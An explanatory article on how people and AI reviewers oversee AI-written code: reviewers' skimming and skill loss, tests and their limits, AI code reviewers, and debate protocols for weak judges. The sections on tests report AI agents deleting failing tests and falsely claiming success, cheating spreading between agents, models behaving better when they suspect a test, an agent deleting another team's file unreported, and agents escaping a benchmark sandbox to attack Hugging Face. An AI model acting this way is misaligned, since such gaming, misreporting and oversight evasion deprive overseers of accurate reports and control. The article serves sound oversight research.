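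Most of these shortcuts depend on the agent's own account of its work. The agent helps write the plan, writes the summary and often writes the tests, so an early misunderstanding can appear in all of them. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is useful only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

The developers had practical reasons for reading less. One spent a long time working out code they had not written just to make a very small change, such as to a font size. Others pointed out that an agent asked to fix one thing may change several, so the reviewer has to start again after every correction. Still, one participant read and approved every line, because colleagues make decisions that rely on someone knowing exactly how the code works. The study had 17 participants, too few to estimate how common each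 habit is. They mostly gave agents small tasks, and reviewers who skim are likely to miss more when an agent has worked for a whole day.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", mainly in industrial plants. An automatic system does the routine work, and the human operator handles unusual events. But operators maintain their skills, and their sense of what the plant is doing, through the routine work, so when they have to take over, they are out of practice and facing a harder problem than usual. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same is now happening to people who supervise AI agents. A programmer who has barely written code for a year may have to find the kind of error that the model could not avoid.

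In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a related worry, that people who learn with AI never acquire the skill. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. They were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. Those with the assistant scored 17% lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. They did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, all of which a reviewer needs.

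Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been more able or more curious to begin with.

Other experiments have found different average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant *raised* scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Both trials suggest that people can learn from AI when they use it to understand something, but learn little from work they hand over to it. Neither tested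 Bainbridge's claim directly, which would require following skilled programmers for years after they stopped writing code themselves.

### Making people read better, or having them read less

Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of current agents as much as human weakness. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving. They produce more reasoning and intermediate steps than anyone can follow. They also present a recommendation before the user has formed an opinion, which makes the user more likely to agree with it. If developers train on these approvals, the model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny further. This last point is a prediction, and much of the evidence for the others comes from research on older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts.

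They suggest interface changes meant to make people think at the moments that matter. The software could ask reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's, or to name the assumption their approval rests on. It could also refuse to take a consequential step until someone has explicitly verified it. To save attention for those moments, the user could decide in advance what the agent may do alone, and the agent could present each finished piece of work in a single batch, so that related changes appear together.

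Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who approves 6 of 20 planted faults has a false acceptance rate of about 30% for faults of that kind. If the planted faults are about as hard to spot as real ones, this would directly measure how often reviewers miss errors, which comment counts and reversions show only indirectly.

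These measures have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Added friction also slows each review, which is hard on people whose workload has just doubled. Better interfaces would not help with the pull requests that no person opens.

Some developers would rather stop reading the code line by line. One, interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, argued that people should check the tests instead. If the tests covered everything the product should do, a team could treat the code as a black box and have the AI regenerate it whenever the requirements changed. Mitchell and colleagues would at least agree that reviewing finished output is not enough, since they want people involved while the agent is working. The experience of He and colleagues' company also partly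 supports this view.

The condition that the tests capture everything is hard to meet. A program could pass every test of its login page and still accept a secret password that nobody thought to test for. A team that never reads its code also loses the other benefit of review, having somebody who knows how the program works when it fails unexpectedly. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues want to test for that knowledge directly by having the people responsible explain their work to an auditor.

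He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. For example, a team might let a new button colour through on automated checks alone, but require a person to read any change to the code that handles passwords.

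## Can tests and AI reviewers find what people miss?

When nobody reads a code change, companies rely on automated checks, mostly tests. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the programmer expects. Once someone has written a test, a computer can repeat it after every change at almost no cost. AI reviewers are models that examine code and report faults. They cost more to run than tests but can look for problems that nobody has written a test for.

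### What a passed test establishes

Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the number of days in a year. The task includes two visible tests, which the agent can read while it works: 2023 should return 365 and 2024 should return 366. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes both but gets 2100 wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A program that returns 366 for 2024 and 365 for every other year also passes. Unless the tests cover every possible input, some wrong program can always pass them.

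Hidden tests are ones the agent never sees, so memorising the visible answers doesn't help it pass them. An overseer who held back a test for 2028 would catch the program that recognises only 2024, and a hidden test for 2100 would catch the program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. But hidden tests cover only what their author thought of, and an author who believes the same every-fourth-year rule will write that mistake into the tests.

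Randomly generated inputs depend less on anyone's imagination. If a fault affects a share q of all inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

The every-fourth-year rule is wrong in 75 of every 10,000 years, so q is 0.75%. Testing 100 random years would miss the fault 47% of the time, and testing 1,000 would miss it about 0.05% of the time. If 1,000 random tests of a program all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs. That holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and customers may use the program quite differently.

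Random testing is good at finding common accidental faults but nearly useless against a fault that someone has deliberately hidden behind a rare trigger. For example, if a login page secretly accepts one password of eight lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion candidates, and a million random attempts have roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it.

The tester also has to recognise a wrong answer to an input that nobody chose in advance. They can compare the program's answers with those of an older program that people trust, or check a property that every correct answer must have. For example, any 400 consecutive years contain 146,097 days, but a program that counts every fourth year as a leap year gives 146,100. An overseer would need a formal proof to cover every input at once.

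### Passing the test without doing the task

Developers also use tests to train models. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes passing unit tests, which check small parts of a program, as a proxy for working code. A program that just returns the answers the tests expect earns the same reward as one that solves the problem, so training can teach a model this shortcut. An agent that can edit files can also rewrite or delete a failing test.

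*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy, then tried to detect the cheating with hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model that judged the agent's work. The language model did very well in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. One likely reason is that honest mistakes fail hidden tests just as memorised answers do. The difference may not matter to an overseer deciding whether to accept one program, but it matters when deciding whether to trust the agent with the next one.

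Agents do this in ordinary work as well. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests to a new format, removed a failing test, noted this in its private reasoning, and then told the user that the tests were converted. Other agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. At that rate, a company with 5,000 sessions a month would have about 100 cases of severe misrepresentation a month.

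How often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks varies enormously between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company repeated each variant five times.

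| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise, so neighbouring models may belong in a different order. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. But chance cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Besides cheating on software tests, Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared.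 It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, but it would have passed a test that measured only free space.

A low score may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment using a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Telling the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same thing barely changed its rate, which went from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use. The experiment covered only one task, so it is weak evidence of how much this effect would change Gray Swan's figures.

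The same researcher nearly dismissed several of the cheating cases as errors by the automatic grader because the model's explanations sounded so reasonable. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's description of its solution differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. A reader who checked only the explanation would have accepted the work.

Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident began when about 1,200 agents looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer, exchanging more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

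Cheating can also spread between agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the shared record labelled it as rejected, and 34% still did so when an AI reviewer had rejected it. Even on a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen a cheat succeed went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those who had seen no earlier work. Cheats can therefore spread after being rejected if other agents can still read them. A company might have to remove rejected work from the shared record, although people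 may want to keep a copy to study what went wrong.

### CriticGPT

AI reviewers can look for faults that tests do not cover. An early one was CriticGPT, which OpenAI built in 2024 from a model in the GPT-4 family. It reviewed short pieces of Python code from ChatGPT and commented on particular lines. In one example, a program had to prevent access to files outside a folder called "/safedir". The program only checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so files in a folder named "/safedir-private" would have passed. CriticGPT pointed out the mistake and suggested a safer comparison.

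To train an AI reviewer, someone has to judge whether its comments are right, and people who cannot find a bug may also struggle to assess a confident claim about one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, dealt with this by having contractors plant the bugs. Each contractor added a subtle bug to a program ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also ran an existing AI critic on the altered program three times, and were supposed to make the bug harder to find if the critic caught it every time.

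The contractor then ranked several critiques of the program, knowing of at least one planted bug that a critique should mention. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF. The planted bugs made the contractors' judgements more consistent, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. A separate difficulty is that planted bugs may not represent the mistakes models really make.

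McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with people from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked to review code, both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

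People did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they did not know the relevant software libraries or the bugs were hard. McAleese and colleagues note that some people could surely beat the models. The result applies to the people the company was using to judge its models' code.

CriticGPT also invented problems, and raised trivial ones, far more often than people did. A critic can easily catch more bugs by reporting more suspicions, but it will also raise more false alarms. Engineers describe this balance using *precision*, the share of reported problems that are real, and *recall*, the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. If a program has ten bugs and a reviewer makes twelve reports, six of which correctly identify different bugs, the reviewer's precision is 50% and its recall is 60%. OpenAI generated several critiques of different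 lengths for each program and could adjust the balance without retraining the critic by changing how much weight it gave to length.

The researchers also gave some contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. These contractors wrote much more thorough reviews than people working alone, with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone, but their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. They helped mainly by removing false alarms, which doesn't catch bugs that CriticGPT missed.

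In a further experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and mistaken critiques may have convinced some raters. Still, the critic led people to hundreds of errors in data the company had considered good.

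### An AI reviewer in daily use

CriticGPT reviewed one short program at a time, which made it unsuitable for real software, where a change in one file can break something in another. By December 2025, OpenAI was using a much more capable reviewer on every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

The review starts when an engineer submits a pull request, or earlier if the engineer asks. The AI reviewer receives the changed lines and can search the rest of the codebase, for example to find every place that uses an altered function. It can also run code to check for a possible problem, such as a change that fails on an empty list. It then selects which possible problems to report, and the author of the change decides what to do about them.

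OpenAI tested whether an AI reviewer does better when it can see the whole codebase and run code. The models reviewed recent changes to popular open-source projects, and people judged their comments. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also see the whole codebase and run code, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained specifically for review did better still.

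The company deliberately accepted lower recall in exchange for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people stop using a safety tool if it is slow or noisy, and then it catches nothing. They want the reviewer to report the findings with the greatest value according to this rule:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose the reviewer estimates a 50% chance that a change contains a bug that would take engineers 300 minutes to deal with later. Checking the report takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30 through interruption and lost trust. The expected value of reporting is 150 − 15 − 15 = 120 minutes, so the report is worth making. If the chance is only 10%, the value is 30 − 15 − 27 = −12 minutes, and the reviewer should not report it. With these numbers, the break-even point is about 14%.

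Whether a suspected flaw is worth reporting depends heavily on the stakes. Even a 1% suspicion is worth reporting if the security flaw would waste 6,000 minutes, while a spelling mistake that wastes five minutes is not worth a comment even if the reviewer is certain, since a person needs longer than that to check it. The rule is only as good as its estimates, and the harm from the least familiar faults is probably the hardest to estimate. The rule also adds together losses that fall on different people. An engineer loses the 15 minutes, but customers may be harmed if the reviewer stays silent about a real flaw. Developers can change the balance by giving the reviewer their own instructions, so a bank could ask for more warnings than a hobbyist.

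Allowing a reviewer to miss more bugs raises its false acceptance rate, which matters once people treat a lack of comments as approval. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and the reviewer reports 60 of the faulty changes and raises no false alarms. Of the 940 changes without a comment, 40 are faulty, so the chance of a serious fault in one of them is about 4%, down from 10% before review. That is useful but far from a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" for this reason.

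When OpenAI trains models to write code, the automatic check can be more sensitive than in daily use, because a false alarm does not waste anybody's time. The check can also use extra information about the task's requirements, whereas in daily use the reviewer often has to infer what the author wanted from an incomplete description. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same reviewer for training and daily use, since a model trained to pass its checks might learn to write overly cautious or stylised code that makes later review harder.

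In practice, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. How often authors changed the code is only a rough guide to how often the comments were right, because an author may ignore a correct comment about a minor fault or let an agent apply a mistaken suggestion without checking it. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes have needed a bug fix, but gives no figure.

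Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in the same change at once. The agents try to verify each suspected bug, discard false alarms and rank the rest by severity. A review takes around 20 minutes and generally costs $15–25, so a company with a thousand pull requests a month might pay $20,000. The system cannot approve a change, so a person still makes that decision.

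The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced this system. The system found problems in 84% of changes longer than a thousand lines, with an average of 7.5 in each. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but that may understate its errors, because an engineer who ignores a doubtful comment does not mark it. OpenAI's figures count what code authors did with the comments, so one cannot compare the two companies' reviewers on these numbers.

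In one case, an engineer made a one-line change that looked routine. The system flagged that the change would prevent users from logging in to the service. The engineer fixed it and said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem themselves.

### Faults that had already got past people

Testing an AI reviewer on faults that existing checks missed shows whether it adds anything to those checks. Anthropic did this with the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users.

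The finding suggests that the AI reviewer notices some things people do not, but it doesn't show that the reviewer is better than Anthropic's engineers. The sample contains only bugs that people missed, so human reviewers score zero on it by definition, and it leaves out everything they caught. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms engineers would have had to read to find those bugs. About two-thirds of the bugs behind past incidents would have got past both the people and the AI reviewer.

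AI tools have also found serious flaws in software that anyone can inspect. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to an article in The Next Web that month, security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Earlier that year, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software within a few weeks. People could have found such flaws, but they had not searched as much code as closely.

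Finding so many flaws creates work for people, who have to confirm and repair them. Anthropic says the bottleneck in computer defence has moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them quickly enough. Attackers can run the same kind of audit. McAleese and colleagues noted this in 2024, although they did not think CriticGPT was good enough to make a difference. An unrepaired flaw that a model has found may be more dangerous than one that nobody knows about.

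### Do the writer and the reviewer share blind spots?

An AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes that an AI writer makes. Suppose a model leaves 100 faults in a program, and a person and an AI reviewer would each miss 40 of them. About 16 faults get past both if their misses are independent, but all 40 do if they miss the same ones, and then the second review adds nothing. A model may also be unusually bad at finding faults in its own code, because the ones that remain are those it missed while writing.

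OpenAI's writer and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer will probably still catch some of the writer's mistakes, because finding an input that breaks a program is often easier than writing a correct program. Running the code also provides evidence that does not depend on the model's judgment, such as a crash in a program that the reviewer had predicted would work.

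Trębacz and colleagues tested an AI reviewer on bugs that people at OpenAI had already confirmed, varying how much computation it could use. Even with a small fraction of the computation the AI writer had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. However, it consistently found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code, and the share it found in AI-written code fell faster when it had less computation. These results would be expected if the AI writer and reviewer shared blind spots, but the bugs in AI-written code may simply have been harder to find, since the writer could have avoided the easy ones.

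The experiment could also have missed the worst blind spots. Its bugs came from comments that an earlier OpenAI review model had made and people had confirmed, so it could not have included a bug that every OpenAI model overlooks. Anthropic's study of past incidents avoids this problem because real failures revealed the bugs. But the company describes the code as the work of its engineers, so the study provides little evidence of how well Claude finds its own mistakes.

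A better experiment would combine the two. Researchers could collect incidents traced to AI-written code, then have models from several companies review the original changes, including the model that wrote them. If that model missed many faults that the others caught, companies would have a good reason to buy their reviewer from a different AI developer. If all the models missed the same faults, switching would not help, and people or better tests would have to find them. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, so the second result is quite possible.

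An ambiguous request can lead a code writer and a reviewer to make the same mistake, even if they are different models. If a customer asks for a report of "last month's sales" and means the last 30 days, the writer may use the previous calendar month instead. A reviewer that reads the request the same way can then find the code correct. Asking the customer would settle which period they meant, but running the program or adding a second reviewer would not.

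OpenAI says it also watches for its model learning to avoid its own checks, but acknowledges that it has no clean way to measure this. It compares how often the reviewer finds useful problems in AI-written and human-written changes, and concludes that the reviewer has so far remained similarly effective. A fall in the rate for AI-written changes would be hard to interpret, because the model could have learned to hide its faults or stopped making them.

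### Judging work that nobody can run

An AI reviewer can run a program to see what it does, but it cannot test a research proposal this way. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. A Claude model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final collection contains 92 pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence.

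Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the collection's choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points either way, so it may have done little better than chance. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one below it, so the models' progress at writing code and finding bugs had not carried over to this test.

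The only ground truth here is the opinion of the researchers, who may sometimes prefer the worse proposal. A model that disagreed with them could be right, but a company that wanted to rely on it would have to show this, perhaps by funding both proposals and comparing the results years later. Until then, an AI reviewer's opinion of a research plan deserves much less weight than its report of a crash.

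### What the reviewer should show people

The form of a reviewer's advice affects how well people use it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked facts in AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. When the assistant showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, people relied on it too much. When it showed only the search results and evidence it had found, they were better at deciding when to trust it. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone.

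This result is about factual claims, so it may not carry over to code. If it does, an AI reviewer should give the input that makes a program fail before it gives an opinion. An engineer can run that input and see the failure in seconds, even if they would struggle to read the code. When the reviewer finds nothing, it could list what it tried, such as empty files, negative payments and expired passwords. The engineer might then notice that it never tried two customers paying at the same moment.

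## Can stronger systems be made to show their errors to a weaker judge?

When an AI reviewer reports that a program crashes, an engineer can check by running it, but other claims by the reviewer are as hard to judge as the code. The reviewer might report that a change will corrupt customers' records, while the model that wrote the change disagrees. An engineer who can't follow either explanation still has to decide which one to accept.

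Researchers have tried three ways to help the judge, the person or weaker model that decides whether a stronger system's output is right. Two systems can argue until they disagree only about something the judge can check. The overseer can split a hard judgement into smaller ones. Or the developer can train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can follow.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

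Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two systems see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and both improve through many debates. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

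*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a pull request, and a dispute over a payroll program could go much the same way. Alice, the system that wrote the program, says it is correct. Bob says it pays nothing for a night shift that starts on 31 December. Alice replies that a date library counts the hours and returns eight. Bob says the library returns zero when a shift runs into a new year. Alice quotes the library's documentation, which says such shifts work. Bob answers that the documentation is for version 3, which fixed the fault, and that the company's server runs version 2. The judge can now look up the version number and ignore the rest of the program.

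The judge relies on each system to contest whatever it can. Alice did not deny that version 2 has the fault, so the judge can treat that as agreed. But if the server runs version 3, the judge learns only that Bob's objection failed. That is good evidence that the program as a whole is correct only if Bob would have found a better objection had there been one.

### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out how much debate could add to a judge's abilities. They modelled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one system proposes an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check, such as what the factors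 of 8,051 are. With a debate of polynomially many turns, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how this works. Alice says there are 78,498 primes below one million, with 41,538 in the lower half of the range and 36,960 in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the counts for the two halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Alice cannot defend a false total, even though the judge only does some addition and one simple test. The same method can settle a dispute about a million-step calculation by narrowing it to one step.

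The theorem assumes that both systems play perfectly, with no limit on their computing power. Bob has to know the right count for every range, or he may challenge the wrong half. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the small question at the end. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with people. In their own experiment, the judge was a simple program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels of an image. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debating systems chose which pixels to reveal.

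Later theorists have tried to relax these assumptions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest system can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the systems must write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. For a pull request, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The systems' goals matter as well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that the judge can still make many mistakes if each debater only minimises its worst-case losses. In the same example, the judge makes few mistakes if the debaters minimise regret, which is how much worse they did than they could have done with hindsight.

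### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater can also win with an argument that everyone knows is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which came up in debate experiments in 2020. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains that the dishonest side made long, complicated arguments that the honest side could not answer simply.

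Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Both systems can learn from a quick test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the numbers from two up to the square root of the 600-digit number into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. For a number as small as 8,051, Bob could find the factor 83 and point to the right range, but nobody knows a practical way to do this for 600 digits on an ordinary computer. Bob has to guess, and if he guesses wrong, the judge sees him challenge a true claim. If he guesses right, Alice can split that range into ten smaller ones.

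Brown-Cohen and colleagues' answer is prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim, splitting it further until a part is small enough for a person to judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly says which way he erred, and loses if she picks the wrong direction. In each round before the last, the protocol measures Bob's error by comparing his estimate for a claim with his later estimates for its parts. In the last round, it compares his estimate with the person's judgement.

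For the 600-digit number, Bob can say that it is almost certainly not prime and that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent, since one range in ten must contain the factor. Suppose Alice bets that 90% is too low for a particular range, and someone could then check that range. Nine times out of ten she would gain 0.1, and one time in ten she would lose 0.9, so on average she would gain nothing. She can profit only if she knows something about the ranges that Bob doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find estimates good enough to keep her from profiting, without using vastly more computation than she does.

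An honest Alice can win if she can answer every subclaim in her own argument correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number. For example, if 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those 600 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. A 1% chance of error in each study therefore means at most a 4% chance that the majority disappears, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps and fails when any one of them fails, ρ is 10.

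Stability also affects how much training the systems need. If each claim has ten parts, the debate goes four levels deep, and Bob challenges parts at random, he finds a single hidden flaw about once in 10,000 debates, which is too rare to teach Alice much. Under the new protocol, the number of debates needed grows with ρ instead of the number of parts, so for ρ = 4 it would be on the order of a few hundred.

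If an argument is unstable, Alice loses even when she is right. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims but does not reward false ones, which is the safer way to fail. It would reject many mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can ruin a proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof checker handle those parts of an argument. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split. Three researchers found that the original main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and they fixed it in the July 2026 version.

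### Splitting one judgement into many

A debate follows a single line of argument, but an overseer can instead split a question into parts and have people or models answer all of them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "factored cognition", in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. Iterated amplification also trains a model on the combined answers.

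Even small error rates add up when every part of a judgement has to be right. If a judgement depends on 100 smaller ones, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 100 are correct is only 37%. Raising the accuracy of each to 99.9% raises that chance to 90%. An overseer could instead have three people make each smaller judgement and take the majority answer. If each person were right 99% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all 100 majority answers are correct would be 97%.

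Splitting a question badly can lead to a wrong conclusion even if every smaller question is answered correctly. An overseer who checks a hundred-page design document one page at a time will miss a danger that depends on two pages together. Asking about every pair of pages takes 4,950 questions and would still miss a danger that involves three. Asking about every group of three takes another 161,700. In a debate, Bob could point to the pages that matter, if he has found them.

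Some tasks can't usefully be split. People recognise faces easily but struggle to say which features they rely on, so a list of questions about noses and chins would lose most of what they know. Judging whether a novel's ending suits its beginning, or whether a program's design will be easy to extend, may also require having the whole work in mind. Splitting a question can also make it harder, as Alice's ten ranges did when a quick test had already settled whether the number was prime.

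### Debates in front of real judges

Early experiments on debate had conflicting results, partly because the judges had different information. Several used questions about a short story. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one- or two-turn debates between people did not help judges who could read part of the story for a limited time. A year later Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the story but could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

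In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories hidden from the judge. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly and weaker models 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who saw no debate. But much of that gain may have come from the passages of the story that debaters could quote to the judge. The same year, researchers at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, code and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In these tasks the judge could see the whole question, and debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

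Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the adviser, argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate did better than consultancy in experiments where researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Assigning answers this way can make advisers look worse than they would be in use. If a model is right 90% of the time when it chooses its own answer, a judge who always believes it is also right 90% of the time, but that judge's accuracy falls to 50% if researchers assign the answer by a coin toss.

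*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people, with 507 participants across five experiments. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Participants chose between two statements before the debate and again after it.

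| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

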